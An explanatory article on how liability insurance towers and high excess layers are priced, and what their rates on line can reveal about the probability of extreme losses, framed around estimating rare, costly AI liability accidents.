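# Pricing of high excess insurance layers as evidence about extreme AI liability losses

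## What are an insurance tower, a layer and a rate on line?

Liability insurance pays what a company owes to other people when its products, services or conduct harm them. For a yearly premium, the insurer covers court awards and settlements up to an agreed maximum, usually with some or all of the lawyers' fees. A large company usually buys this protection as a stack of policies from many insurers, each covering a different band of loss. The highest policies, called high excess layers, pay only after a very large loss has used up everything beneath them. Insurers who sell those policies lose money if such a loss happens, so the prices they charge carry some information about how likely they think it is. For a company that develops artificial intelligence (AI), the prices would carry information about very costly AI accidents, which have hardly any claims history.

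Unlike most other things a company insures, liability has no natural ceiling. A fire insurer can work out what a building would cost to replace, but there is no similar way to work out the most a company might one day owe to other people. LA Metro's *Excess Liability Insurance Program* (2025), a report to the Los Angeles transport authority's board, says that without cover the agency would face unlimited liability for injury and property claims, mostly from its buses and trains.

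### Why one insurer seldom carries the whole risk

An insurer stays solvent by selling many policies that mostly do not produce large claims in the same year, and a single very large policy undermines this protection. *Professional Liability*, a training presentation for actuaries (DeLucca 2019), describes an insurer that covers the directors and officers of public companies against lawsuits. It collects $100m a year on 100 policies, each with a maximum payout of $25m. It makes a profit if there are fewer than three full payouts and a loss if there are more than three, and it may take years to find out which. If the same insurer had sold one customer a $400m policy, a single claim could have cost it four years' premium.

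Insurers limit how much cover they sell to any one buyer. DeLucca writes that few will commit $25m or more, and many offer much less. Cleveland's transit agency, GCRTA, has $95m of liability cover, and its *Casualty Insurance Program Renewal* (2026) gives $10m as the most any one insurer would provide. LA Metro's *Excess Liability Insurance Program* (2024) reports that the agency's broker approached more than 25 insurers in the United States, London, the rest of Europe and Bermuda to fill a $300m programme.

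Capacity is the trade's term for the total limit that insurers are willing to sell for a given risk. It can shrink for reasons that have little to do with the buyer. The American Public Transportation Association (APTA, 2021) reported that insurers were cutting back cover for commuter railways, including some with few or no losses, and that premiums had risen by as much as 80%. APTA was arguing for a federal insurance programme at the time, so it had reason to stress these problems, but it also noted that high excess cover was scarce in many industries.

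### An invented tower, and four losses

An insurance tower is the stack of policies that together cover one company's losses up to a total limit. The example below illustrates the other terms using an invented company and figures.

The company pays the first $100m of any loss itself, which is called its retention. The primary policy, the first insurance to pay, covers up to the next $100m. Two excess layers follow, each starting where the one below runs out. A layer is usually written as its size followed by its starting point, so "$100m excess of $200m" (often "$100m xs $200m") pays the part of a loss between $200m and $300m. This layer's limit, the most it will pay, is $100m. Its attachment point, the loss at which it starts to pay, is $200m, and its exhaustion point, the loss at which it has paid its whole limit, is $300m. The top layer is $200m excess of $300m, so cover ends at $500m.

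| Who pays (in $m) | Loss of $150m | Loss of $350m | Loss of $500m | Loss of $5bn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company: first $100m | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Primary: $100m excess of $100m | 50 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Excess: $100m excess of $200m | 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Top: $200m excess of $300m | 0 | 50 | 200 | 200 |
| Company again: everything above $500m | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4,500 |

If the loss is $150m, the company pays its $100m, the primary insurer pays the other $50m, and the two excess insurers pay nothing. If the loss is $350m, the primary insurer and the first excess insurer pay their full limits, and the insurer of the top layer pays $50m. If the loss is $5bn, every insurer pays its full limit, for a total of $400m, or 8% of the loss. The company has to cover the other $4.6bn, and the people it harmed bear whatever it cannot pay.

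For any layer with attachment point A and limit L, the payment on a loss of size x is

min(L, max(0, x − A)).

The layer pays nothing for losses below A. Between A and A + L, its payment rises dollar for dollar with the loss, and above A + L it stays at L. The top layer therefore pays the same $200m for a $500m loss as for a $5bn one. *Basics of Reinsurance Pricing* (Clark, 1996) shows the same effect in ordinary claims data, using a layer of $400,000 excess of $100,000. A loss of about $340,000 costs that layer about $240,000, while losses of about $833,000 and $1.16m each cost it exactly $400,000, so its payments alone don't show which of those two losses was larger.

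### Rate on line

The rate on line is a layer's annual premium divided by its limit, which lets insurers compare the prices of layers of different sizes. IRMI's *Rate on line* gives the example of a $2m premium for $10m of cover, which is a rate on line of 20%. Dividing the limit by the annual premium gives the payback period, the time it takes for premiums to add up to one full payout. In this example it is five years.

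Companies rarely publish what they pay for each layer. Even LA Metro's 2025 board paper, which names every insurer above the primary band and the size of nearly every share, gives only a total premium. Some public bodies do publish layer prices, because their boards approve the purchase in public. *Fiscal Year 2026/27 Insurance Renewal* (Uppendahl, 2026) sets out the proposed liability tower of a Californian public district, with $25m of cover above a $500,000 retention. The prices in the table are observed, and the last column is calculated by division.

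| Layer, from the bottom | Insurer | Limit | Annual premium | Rate on line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Great American E&S | $5m | $531,068 | 10.6% |
| Second | Accredited Specialty | $5m | $265,534 | 5.3% |
| Third | Starstone Specialty | $5m | $186,137 | 3.7% |
| Fourth | Gemini | $10m | $195,526 | 2.0% |

The fourth layer's rate on line is $195,526 divided by $10m, a little under 2%, with a payback period of about 51 years. A dollar of cover at the top of this tower costs less than a fifth of what it costs at the bottom, as expected, since fewer losses reach that high. But the lower price doesn't show that anyone estimated the chance of loss separately for each layer. The second premium is half the first to the dollar, which looks more like a ratio applied to the price below than a fresh estimate, though Uppendahl gives no reason for it. DeLucca says the market price of each successive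 layer rarely follows any actuarial assessment.

People who buy liability cover often quote a price per million instead, which is the rate on line in other units. Metropolitan Water District (2021), a public water supplier in California, told its board that a layer of $40m excess of $60m would cost $277,749, or $6,943 per million, a rate on line of 0.69%. The district was also quoted $232,500 for a smaller layer that would stop at $85m instead of $100m. The difference of $45,249 is in effect the price of the last $15m, a rate on line of 0.30%, compared with 0.93% for the $25m below it. A rate on line is an average across the layer, so in a wide layer it can hide a steep fall in price from bottom to top.

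Comparisons between towers are much less reliable. Metrolink, the commuter railway around Los Angeles, needed about $55m of extra cover in 2026 to bring its tower to $402m. Del Rio (2026), in *Annual Renewal of Insurance Program for 2026-27 Fiscal Year*, attributes a premium increase of about $600,000 to this extra cover. If all of that increase belongs to the new cover, the rate on line is roughly 1.1%. This is higher than the water district's 0.69%, even though the railway's extra cover starts at losses several times larger. But the two buyers run different risks and bought five years apart, and Del Rio expected the extra limit to need insurers from outside the existing programme, who typically charge more. A rate on line of 1.1% therefore doesn't, by itself, imply a 1.1% chance of a loss reaching that layer.

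### What the policy wording changes

In the invented tower, there is only one loss in the year, every layer has identical terms, and the loss figure already includes legal costs. Real policies are more complicated on all three points.

- Follow-form wording means that an excess policy adopts the terms of the policy beneath it, apart from its own limit, attachment point and price, so that a loss the lower insurer covers should not fall outside the upper one.
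- In a shared layer, several insurers each take a fixed part of the same band: a 20% share of a $100m layer is a $20m commitment, and in LA Metro's 2025 proposal eight insurers split the top layer of $35m excess of $265m.
- Occurrence cover responds if the injury or damage happened during the policy year, while claims-made cover responds if someone brings the claim during that year, whenever the harm took place.
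- An annual aggregate limit caps the total for the year, so a policy such as the one in BETARMA's *Directors, Officers And Trustees Liability Renewal Quote* (2026), with $4m for each occurrence and $4m in aggregate, could have nothing left after one bad claim.
- Where defence costs count inside the limit, as they do in that same quote, every dollar spent on lawyers leaves a dollar less for the people harmed, whereas BETARMA's *Healthcare Entity Comprehensive Liability Renewal Quote* (2026) puts them outside the per-occurrence limit.

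The treatment of legal costs can shift a lot of money between layers. Clark gives the example of a $640,000 loss with $320,000 of legal costs and a layer of $600,000 excess of $400,000. The layer pays $560,000 if the costs count as part of the loss, but $360,000 if it pays costs in proportion to its share of the loss. Two layers with the same notation and rate on line may therefore cover different things, so anyone who infers a probability from a price has to know which wording the insurer was pricing.

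### The tower and the reinsurance behind it

"Rate on line" comes from reinsurance, the insurance that insurers buy for themselves. Artemis' *Rate on line or ROL (reinsurance)* defines it as a measure of what an insurer must pay for reinsurance. Patrik's (2001) *Reinsurance*, a textbook chapter for actuaries, describes a contract in which a reinsurer agrees to pay a stated share of the claims an insurer pays, either on a single policy or on a set of policies. Much reinsurance also comes in layers, with attachment points and limits, so its structure can look just like that of a company's tower.

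Reinsurance is a separate set of contracts. In the invented tower, the insurer of the top layer might pass half of its $200m to reinsurers, but the company would still claim the full $200m from that insurer. A company's layer covers that company's losses, while a reinsurance treaty usually covers many policyholders at once. Patrik describes "clash" layers that attach above the limit of any single policy. Losses can reach these layers when one event causes claims on several policies, a problem insurers call accumulation. A rate on line from such a treaty is therefore a price for losses across a portfolio and shouldn't be read as the price of one company's risk.

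The two markets still affect each other. In 2024 LA Metro warned its board that the price was somewhat uncertain because its primary insurer had to replace its own reinsurer. In 2026 Del Rio reported that many insurers had reduced capacity or stopped writing liability insurance because reinsurance had become more expensive for syndicates, the groups of insurers that write policies at Lloyd's of London. A company can therefore pay more for its top layer even if its own operations haven't changed.

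Insurers often have no past losses in a high layer on which to base its price. LA Metro's *Excess Liability Insurance Program for Operations*, an earlier paper from the same agency, proposed doubling its cover to $200m but said that "predicting losses in these higher layers is impossible", since no single incident had come near the limits. Insurers sold the cover anyway, and the agency's total premium fell by more than $480,000. They had priced losses that the agency thought nobody could predict, but they would have to pay for those losses if they occurred. The insurer at the top of the invented tower owes $200m whether the loss is $500m or $5bn, so it is unclear what the price of the highest layer can show about the losses above it.

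## How does a layer's price translate into a probability of extreme loss?

The price of the top layer is evidence about losses between $300m and $500m, though it may not show how far a loss could exceed $500m. If an insurer expects to pay out an average of $2m a year on a layer with a $200m limit, it must put the chance of losses of that size at roughly 1% a year.

The exceedance probability, S(x), is the annual probability of a covered loss above $x million. The loss on line is a layer's expected annual loss divided by its limit. It is usually lower than the rate on line because the premium also includes a loading for expenses, capital, profit and uncertainty. The derivation below ignores the loading and assumes that the company suffers at most one loss a year.

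### From expected payments to probabilities

Imagine cutting the top layer into 200 slices, each $1m thick. The lowest slice, from $300m to $301m, pays its full $1m if the loss is above $301m and nothing if the loss is below $300m. Its expected payment is therefore very close to $1m multiplied by S(300). The next slice has an expected payment of about $1m multiplied by S(301), and so on up to $500m. Adding up the slices gives the expected loss on the whole layer. As the slices get thinner the approximation improves, and in the limit the sum becomes an integral. For a layer with attachment point A and limit L,

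expected annual loss = ∫ S(x) dx, taken from x = A to x = A + L.

Lee derives the same formula from a drawing in *The Mathematics of Excess of Loss Coverages and Retrospective Rating*. The drawing shows losses as vertical strips, ordered from smallest to largest, with horizontal lines at the bottom and top of the layer. The area of the strips between the two lines is the layer's expected loss. Adding up that area in horizontal strips gives the integral above. Adding it up in vertical strips gives the same total but requires working out a separate payment for each size of loss.

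Dividing both sides by L turns the expected loss into the loss on line, and turns the integral into the average value of S(x) across the layer. S(x) can't rise as x grows, since any loss above $400m is also above $300m. Its average must therefore lie between its values at the two ends of the layer:

S(A + L) ≤ loss on line ≤ S(A).

Fackler (2019), in *Three-layer problems and the GPD*, gives the same bounds and describes the loss on line as "a kind of average loss frequency". The loss on line and its two bounds are equal only if every loss that enters the layer also exceeds the top of it, which Fackler considers rather unrealistic.

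### The invented tower in numbers

The invented company needs a loss curve, and this one is invented too:

S(x) = 0.04 × (100/x), for x of 100 or more, in $m.

The company has a 4% chance each year of a loss above its $100m retention. The chance of exceeding a given amount halves each time the amount doubles, so it is 2% at $200m and 1% at $400m. Integrating this probability from A to A + L gives a layer's expected annual loss in $m as 4 × ln((A + L)/A), where A is the loss above which the layer pays, L is the most it pays, and ln is the natural logarithm.

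| Layer | S(x) at attachment point | Expected annual loss | Loss on line | S(x) at exhaustion point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Primary: $100m excess of $100m | 4.00% | $2.77m | 2.77% | 2.00% |
| Excess: $100m excess of $200m | 2.00% | $1.62m | 1.62% | 1.33% |
| Top: $200m excess of $300m | 1.33% | $2.04m | 1.02% | 0.80% |

For the top layer, the expected loss is 4 × ln(500/300), or $2.04m. Dividing this by the $200m limit gives a loss on line of 1.02%, which lies between S(500) at 0.8% and S(300) at 1.33%, as the bounds require.

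Adding up the expected loss by size of loss gives the same answer. The loss has a 0.8% chance of exceeding $500m, in which case the layer pays $200m, and this contributes $1.6m to the expected loss. The loss has a further 0.53% chance of ending inside the layer, where the average payment is $83m, and this contributes the other $0.44m. So more than three quarters of the top layer's expected loss comes from losses bigger than the whole tower.

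The top layer also has a larger expected loss in dollars than the layer beneath it, but only because it is twice as wide. With this curve, doubling both the attachment point and the limit leaves the expected loss unchanged. A layer of $200m excess of $200m would have an expected loss of $2.77m a year, the same as the primary. Clark notes the same property in one of the curves that actuaries fit to liability claims. Dollar figures can therefore make it seem that risk doesn't fall with height, even though the probability of a loss falls steadily.

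### Working back from the prices

Someone outside the insurer knows at best each layer's loss on line and has to work back to the curve. The bounds still help, because each boundary between layers in a tower is the top of one layer and the bottom of the next. The layer just below $300m has a loss on line of 1.62% and the layer just above it has 1.02%, so S(300) must lie between those two figures. In the same way, S(200) must lie between 1.62% and 2.77%. These ranges don't require choosing a formula for the curve.

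There is no layer above $500m to compare with, so the outsider can put an upper limit of 1.02% on S(500) but no lower limit above zero. S(x) could stay at 1.62% until about $426m and then drop to zero, and the top layer's expected loss would still be $2.04m. To get a lower limit, the outsider has to assume something about the shape of the curve. Fackler notes that actuaries often assume the curve flattens as losses grow, so that each further $1m reduces S(x) by less than the last. The average of S(x) across a layer then can't be higher than the midpoint of its values at the two ends. Since the top layer's average is 1.02% and S(300) is at most 1.62%, S(500) has to be at least 2 × 1.02% − 1.62%, or 0.42%. The true value of 0.8% is within the resulting range of 0.42% to 1.02%, but the lower limit depends on the assumed shape as well as on the prices.

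### Thinner layers and option prices

Thinner layers would give much tighter ranges. With the invented curve, a layer that attaches at $300m has a loss on line of 1.02% if it is $200m wide, 1.15% at $100m, 1.23% at $50m, 1.31% at $10m and 1.33% at $1m. The last figure matches S(300) to two decimal places. A complete set of very thin layers would trace the whole curve. *Premium Calculation by Transforming the Layer Premium Density* (Wang, 1996) treats S(x) as a price density, meaning the expected cost, per dollar of cover, of an infinitely thin layer at x.

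Insurers don't divide towers into layers this thin. The closest real equivalent is a pair of quotes for the same layer with different limits, like the Californian water district's, which gave a separate price for its last $15m of cover. Lee, crediting another actuary, Miccolis, expresses the idea as a derivative. As an insurer raises a policy's limit, the expected cost rises at a rate proportional to the probability that a loss exceeds that limit.

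Financial economists use the same method on options. A call option pays the amount by which a share price or index ends above an agreed level, the strike. An investor who buys a call with a strike of 300 and sells one with a strike of 500 receives nothing if the index ends below 300, the excess over 300 if it ends between 300 and 500, and 200 if it ends higher. The top layer pays the same amounts, with the loss in place of the index. The net cost of the pair divided by 200 is equivalent to a rate on line. With two strikes very close together, the same calculation gives the price of $1 payable if the index ends above them, and repeating it at successive strikes gives a curve of that price against the index level.

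*Stock Market Insurance Prices, BL Skew, Conditional Marginal Utilities* (Breeden 2024) applies a method of this kind, which Breeden developed with Robert Litzenberger, to options on the S&P 500 index of American shares. The method gives the price of $1 payable only if the index's return falls in a particular range. Investors will pay extra for money that arrives when they are worse off, so a dollar payable after a crash costs more than the chance of a crash alone would justify. In March 2020, early in the coronavirus pandemic, the price of that dollar reached 63% of the price of a dollar paid with certainty. Because the price includes this premium, 63% isn't the probability investors assigned to a crash. Breeden attributes swings like this at least partly to changes in how averse investors are to risk.

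Insurance premiums similarly mix probability with other things. Wang reports a result by the actuary Gary Venter that applies when a wide layer costs the same as the narrower layers that compose it. Each layer's premium then equals its expected loss under some altered version of the loss distribution. Anyone who applies the method to premiums instead of expected losses will therefore get a curve that looks like a valid exceedance curve even if the premiums are mostly loading, and the curve alone won't show how far the loading has shifted it.

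Option traders have many more prices to work with. A tower has perhaps three or four layers, and insurers usually reprice them once a year. Breeden uses strikes from 80% to 120% of the index's current level, and even with that much data he refuses to extrapolate beyond them. Litzenberger had found, as chief risk officer of Goldman Sachs in the late 1990s, that extrapolations into the tails often differed widely from actual market prices.

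### A tail index from two layers

Besides a range at each boundary, most people who want to use a tower's prices want to know how quickly the probability falls as losses grow. The tail index, usually written α, measures this. If S(x), the probability that a loss exceeds x, is proportional to 1/x^α, then doubling x divides that probability by 2^α. In the invented tower the index is 1, so the probability halves with each doubling. With an index of 2, it would fall to a quarter.

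Given the exceedance probability at two loss sizes, x₁ and x₂, the index is

α = ln(S(x₁)/S(x₂)) / ln(x₂/x₁).

A layer's loss on line is an average of S(x), the probability that a loss exceeds x, over the whole layer. Converting it to a probability at one point therefore requires a representative loss size. The geometric midpoint, which is the square root of the attachment point multiplied by the exhaustion point, works well. If the true tail index is 2, the loss on line equals S(x) at that midpoint. If the index is 1, the midpoint is only slightly off. The top layer's loss on line of 1.02% is the value of the invented curve at $391m, and the layer's geometric midpoint is $387m.

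For the two upper layers of the invented tower, the calculation goes as follows.

- The excess layer's midpoint is √(200 × 300), or $245m, and its loss on line is 1.62%.
- The top layer's midpoint is √(300 × 500), or $387m, and its loss on line is 1.02%.
- The index is ln(1.62/1.02) divided by ln(387/245), which is 0.462/0.457, or about 1.01.

Using the primary and top layers instead gives 0.99. Both estimates are close to the true value of 1. The simpler method of putting each loss on line at the layer's attachment point would have given 1.14 for the two upper layers.

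Actuaries who need more precision use software to find the index that reproduces the ratio of the two expected losses. In *Pareto Package Vignette*, Riegel documents software that does this and says there is typically only one answer. In one example, a layer of 30 excess of 10 has an expected loss of 26.66, estimated from past claims, and a layer of 60 excess of 40 has an expected loss of 15.95, estimated from a model. The software gives an index of 1.09, compared with 1.05 from the midpoint method.

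A curve can always be fitted to two layers, so a good fit is no evidence that the curve is right. The same is true of three layers if the analyst uses a more flexible family of curves. Fackler proves that, for any three separate layers whose loss on line falls with height, exactly one curve from the generalised Pareto family matches all three. That family includes curves with long tails and curves that stop at a maximum loss. Towers with more layers can require more complicated curves. Riegel gives an example with losses on line of 20%, 18%, 10% and 8%, which no curve with a single index per layer can match. Riegel's algorithm matches them by allowing two indices per layer.

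Fackler argues that the choice of curve often matters little within a layer. Once an actuary has a figure for expected loss, different curves give similar estimates of how much the payments will vary, provided the layer isn't too wide. But he also says that estimating the expected loss can be "a pretty uncertain enterprise". His argument concerns payments inside the layer, so it doesn't support extending an index above $500m.

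A uniform percentage loading does not affect the index. If every premium is 50% above expected loss, the 50% cancels when one layer's price is divided by another's. But Wang argues that higher layers should carry a larger percentage loading. If insurers follow that principle, an index calculated directly from premiums will be too low, making very large losses look more likely than the insurers believe they are.

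### Several losses in one year

The calculation so far is for a company that has at most one loss a year. If it can have several, and their number doesn't depend on their size, Lee shows that the layer's expected loss is the expected number of losses multiplied by the average payment on each. The integral still holds if S(x) stands for the expected number of losses above x per year, which, unlike a probability, can exceed 1. In Riegel's example above, it is 2.04 for losses larger than 10.

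If losses are independent and occur at a steady average rate, the number in a year follows a Poisson distribution, and the chance of at least one is 1 − e^(−f), where f is the expected number. A frequency of 2.04 then means an 87% chance of at least one loss. At the frequencies typical of high layers, the probability is almost equal to the frequency. For example, a frequency of 1.33% gives a probability of 1.32%.

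Real losses often come in clusters, but clustering tends to weaken in higher layers. Bear and Nemlick, in *Pricing the Impact of Adjustable Features and Loss Sharing Provisions*, work out how the ratio of the variance of the number of losses to its mean changes in those layers. For a Poisson distribution, the ratio is 1. If the ratio for all losses is 3, and 2% of losses reach the layer, the ratio for those that do is 0.98 × 1 + 0.02 × 3, or 1.04. This result requires the size of each loss to be independent of the others. If huge losses always came in pairs from a single cause, an annual frequency of 1.33% would mean only a 0.67% chance of a year with such losses.

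Contract terms such as annual aggregate limits also affect the expected loss. Bear and Nemlick price a hypothetical reinsurance contract whose layer can pay up to four full limits a year, and this cap reduces the expected loss by only 2.4%. Another of their contracts has an annual aggregate deductible, meaning the buyer bears the first part of the year's losses in the layer, which reduces the expected loss by 71%. Claims are expected to be frequent in both layers. For the invented top layer, a cap of one full limit a year would reduce the expected loss by less than 1% if losses are independent.

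Aggregate limits lower in the tower can matter more when interpreting a high layer's price. Suppose the invented company's primary policy will pay no more than $100m in a year, and the company has two separate losses of $200m. The first uses up the primary policy. If the wording lets the excess layer "drop down" to take its place, that layer pays $100m on the second loss, although neither loss was above its usual attachment point of $200m. Its price would then include the chance of several medium-sized losses, and treating it as the chance of a single loss above $200m would overestimate that chance.

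Clark distinguishes these cases with two curves. The occurrence exceedance probability is the chance that at least one event in the year is larger than x, and the annual exceedance probability is the chance that the year's events total more than x. If a layer applies to the company's total losses for the year, the integral is exact for the annual curve, however many losses there are.

### What the calculation needs from the price

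The method starts from expected loss, but insurers publish only premiums, if they publish anything. Deriving the expected loss from a premium requires an estimate of the loading, which can be very uncertain for high layers. Even without that estimate, a premium can set an upper limit on the probability of an extreme loss. If an insurer doesn't sell cover for less than its expected loss, the loss on line is no higher than the rate on line, so the probability of a loss that exhausts the layer is no higher than the rate on line either. The water district's last $15m of cover, between $85m and $100m, cost 0.30% on line. On this reasoning, the insurer put the annual chance of a covered loss above $100m at no more than 0.30%.

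Even this ceiling isn't completely firm. Liability claims can take years to settle, and Clark notes that investment income on the premium counts towards a reinsurer's profit. At 4% interest, a reinsurer needs only $1.68m today to cover an expected payment of $2.04m in five years. Competition can also push prices down. Patrik says it influences a reinsurer's margin in practice, whatever the margin should be in theory.

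The policy also has to cover the kind of loss in question, because S(x) counts only covered losses. An excluded loss adds nothing to the insurer's expected payment, however likely it is. If the top layer excluded the causes of half the losses at every size above $300m, its loss on line would drop from 1.02% to 0.51%, even though the company would be just as likely as before to face a loss that large.

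Finally, a layer's price is evidence of how likely a loss is only if the insurer thought about that likelihood when setting it. Fackler describes an actuary with a dozen past losses, none of them much help at high levels, who assigns a return period of 200 years to a $20m loss. Fackler admits that such a choice may be a bit "political". Anyone working back from a price built on that choice would only recover the actuary's assumption, an annual probability of 0.5%.

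The Californian public district's published layer prices for 2026/27 show how this might look in a real tower. These are premiums, so they include loadings. The midpoint method gives an index of 1.04 between the second and fourth layers, which seems plausible. But it gives 0.69 between the second and third layers, and 1.45 between the third and fourth. The insurers may have thought the risk fell slowly at first and then much faster. A simpler explanation is that underwriters applied ratios to the price of the layer below, in which case the index measures the ratios they chose. The third premium is almost exactly 70% of the second, and the second is half the first.

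## How do underwriters price a layer that no loss has ever reached?

The ratios between the Californian district's layers suggest that its underwriters, the insurance staff who decide which risks to accept and at what price, may have had little other information to use. Clark describes a paradox of reinsurance pricing in which a buyer whose losses were steady enough to price precisely could keep the risk and wouldn't want the cover. A guide from the Institute and Faculty of Actuaries, the British professional body, uses high excess layers as its example of a problem with no data. It also discusses combining loss-based estimates with the market price and last year's price, so a layer's price may partly reflect what was charged before.

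### Adjusting the company's own losses

Experience rating uses the buyer's past losses to predict future ones. An actuary collects perhaps ten years of losses, raises each to the coming year's expected costs, and works out how much of it would fall in the layer. The actuary then adds an allowance for claims that are still growing or not yet reported, and divides the result by a measure of the buyer's size over the same years, such as premium, to get an average cost to apply to the coming year.

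In Clark's example of a layer of $400,000 excess of $100,000, costs rise by 4% a year. A 1993 loss of $94,218 was too small to reach the layer, but at 1997 costs it becomes $110,706 and adds $10,706 to the layer's losses. Twelve losses enter the layer over eight years, and the layer's cost averages 12.4% of the premium on the policies it protects. The cost in single years ranges from nothing to 45%, so the average is unreliable even though losses reach the layer in seven of the eight years.

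Inflation affects excess layers more than the losses beneath them. *Intro to Experience & Exposure Rating*, by Palumbo and DeLucca, gives the example of a $1m loss and a layer that attaches at $900,000. If costs rise by 20%, the loss becomes $1.2m. The part below $900,000 stays the same, so the excess part rises by 200%, from $100,000 to $300,000. Inflation also causes some losses to reach the layer when they would otherwise have fallen short of it, but it doesn't increase the layer's share of a loss that has already exhausted it.

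How much inflation raises the layer's expected loss depends on the tail index. In the invented tower, 20% inflation turns any loss above $250m into one above $300m. If the index is 1, the top layer's expected loss rises by 20%, the same as losses in general. If the index is 2, it rises by 44%.

Pricing is also harder because large liability claims take years to reach their final size, and Palumbo and DeLucca show that the delay grows with the attachment point. Actuaries usually correct for the delay by multiplying the losses reported so far by a factor. But a year with no reported loss in the layer still gives an estimate of zero, and a single early claim can give an enormous one. Clark warns that this often happens when claims develop very slowly, and that actuaries then have to smooth the results.

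The choice of years can also leave out the losses that matter most. A Casualty Actuarial Society (2019) presentation on professional liability notes that insurers tend to give reinsurers ten years of data. By 2019 the bad years of the financial crisis were dropping out of that data, although the presenter thought such a crisis happened about every ten years.

### Free cover

If no adjusted loss reaches the upper part of a layer, experience rating prices that part at zero. Actuaries call this free cover. Morrill (2011), in *Introduction to Exposure Rating*, lists five adjusted claims, the largest of them $500,000. A layer of $250,000 excess of $250,000 would pay a total of $450,000 on these claims. A layer of $750,000 excess of $250,000 would pay the same amount, so the extra $500,000 of cover appears to be free.

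If the invented company has never had a loss above $300m, this method prices its whole top layer at zero. But a clean record is weak evidence that the risk is low. With the invented curve's 1.33% annual chance of a loss above $300m, the company has a 76% chance of going 20 years without one. Even if the annual chance were 5%, it would have a 36% chance of going 20 years without one.

Actuaries usually estimate the cost of the lower part of the layer from the buyer's own losses, then extend the estimate upwards using other companies' losses. In Clark's example, the buyer's losses give a cost of 16% of premium for the lower part and nothing for the upper part. A curve fitted to industry data gives 20% for the lower part and 10% for the upper. Since the upper part costs half as much as the lower on this curve, the actuary selects 8% for the upper part, half of the buyer's 16%. The 16% comes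 from the buyer's own losses, but the ratio between the two parts comes entirely from other companies' losses.

### Borrowing a severity curve

In exposure rating, the actuary estimates the buyer's total expected loss and spreads it over the layers using a severity curve, which describes how large a loss is likely to be if one happens. Insurers often put the curve in a table of increased limits factors, which give the cost of a higher limit as a multiple of the cost of a basic one.

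In one of Palumbo and DeLucca's tables, the factor is 1.0 for a $100,000 limit, 2.0 for $1m and 2.5 for $5m. A policyholder who pays $50 for the basic limit would pay $100 for $1m and $125 for $5m. The actuary can price $4m excess of $1m without any past losses above $1m from this policyholder, by dividing the difference between the two higher factors by the factor for the full policy: (2.5 − 2.0)/2.5, or 20%. If the insurer expects to pay out 60% of the $125 premium, or $75, it expects $15 of that to fall in the layer.

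Morrill considers this an advantage because it lets an actuary price any excess layer, even for entirely new business. But the curve may not fit the buyer. In the United States, the Insurance Services Office (ISO) supplies curves for common risks such as premises, products and commercial vehicles, but DeLucca says professional liability often has no single standard table. He notes that makers of gunpowder and of baby powder face different risks from their work but have similar accounting and investor relations. An actuary can therefore pool shareholder lawsuits across industries more safely than claims for other kinds of harm. It isn't obvious whose losses to pool when pricing an AI developer's liability to the public.

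The choice matters most for the highest layers. Clark warns that their factors depend heavily on the parameter that sets the shape of the tail. In the invented tower, suppose an underwriter keeps the 4% chance of a loss above $100m but uses a tail index of 1.5 instead of 1. The primary layer's loss on line falls from 2.77% to 2.34%, a difference that could easily go unnoticed in claims data. The top layer's loss on line falls by about half, from 1.02% to 0.52%.

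### Charging a fraction of the price below

Many underwriters price a layer as a percentage of the premium for the layer beneath it instead of using the curve. *Does Anyone Really Know What Time It Is* (Economidis, 2021), an article by an executive at the insurer Crum & Forster, gives 60% as a standard benchmark in professional liability when the two layers are the same size. He applies it to two hypothetical towers that cover the same risk up to $20m.

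| Part of the tower | Two layers of $10m | Four layers of $5m |
|---|---|---|
| First $10m | $100,000 | $62,500 + $37,500 = $100,000 |
| Next $10m | $60,000 | $22,500 + $13,500 = $36,000 |
| Total | $160,000 | $136,000 |

The upper $10m costs 40% less in the tower with four layers, although the chance of a loss reaching it is the same. Economidis says this is common, and that at least one broker admits to arranging towers to take advantage of it. He suggests pricing each new layer against all the cover beneath it. The next $10m would then cost 60% of $100,000 however many insurers shared it, though he doesn't claim that 60% is the right figure.

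A constant ratio also implies a particular shape of tail, which perhaps nobody chose. If the invented tower had four $100m layers above the retention, the expected losses of the second, third and fourth would be 58%, 71% and 78% of the layer below. The ratio between equal layers rises towards 100% with a heavy tail like this one, so charging 60% every time makes the price fall much faster than the expected loss. The midpoint method from the previous section, applied to the three excess layers of Economidis' four-layer tower, gives a tail index of 0.93 lower down and 1.47 higher up. The Californian district's index also rose with height.

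Customary ratios also affect price changes. *Umbrella Price Monitoring* (Palisi 2006) describes the pricing of umbrella policies, a common kind of excess liability cover, as a set of factors applied to lower layers. In its example, the primary insurer cuts its price by 5%, and each insurer above cuts its own factor by 5%. The reductions compound, so the highest layer becomes 16.6% cheaper. Each insurer has made the same small concession, but an outsider might infer from the 16.6% drop that insurers had become much less worried about extreme losses.

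Some insurers also set a minimum price. Berkshire Hathaway Specialty Insurance's *Executive Professional Lines Appetite Guide* (2021) gives a minimum of $5,000 per $1 million of limit, or 0.5% on line, even if a ratio would produce a lower price.

It can be hard to tell from the terminology which method an underwriter used. The broker Marsh McLennan Agency uses "increased limit factors" to mean the excess premium relative to the primary price. An actuary would use almost the same term for a table estimated from claims.

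### Giving scenarios a size and a frequency

An underwriter can estimate extreme losses directly by having experts describe possible events one at a time and estimate the cost and frequency of each. The simplest version is the payback method, in which a 1-in-20-year event adds 5% of its cost to the annual price. Clark says reinsurers may still use this for casualty events, which include large liability losses, but rely mainly on engineering-based models for hurricanes and other property catastrophes.

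The following scenarios are invented, and apply to the top layer of the invented tower, $200m excess of $300m.

| Scenario | Loss | Frequency | Top layer pays | Expected annual cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Court award over one product | $350m | 1 in 200 years | $50m | $0.25m |
| Defect that injures many customers | $600m | 1 in 250 years | $200m | $0.80m |
| Failure across several industries | $5bn | 1 in 500 years | $200m | $0.40m |

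The expected loss totals $1.45m a year, a loss on line of 0.73%. That would have been 0.53% if the experts had not thought of the $5bn failure, and 1.53% if they had called it a 1-in-100-year event instead of 1 in 500. No claims record is long enough to show which estimate is right, so the price depends heavily on which experts are asked. Still, this is the only method here that requires someone to consider how this particular company could cause a loss of that size.

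### Lead insurers and followers

A tower with a dozen insurers may contain fewer than a dozen estimates of the risk. Baker and Griffith (2007), who interviewed people in the market for directors' and officers' insurance, found that the primary insurer has the closest relationship with the policyholder. DeLucca says the primary insurer generally has a strong reputation and will offer a large block of cover. If the insurers above it price by ratio, any mistake in its price also affects theirs.

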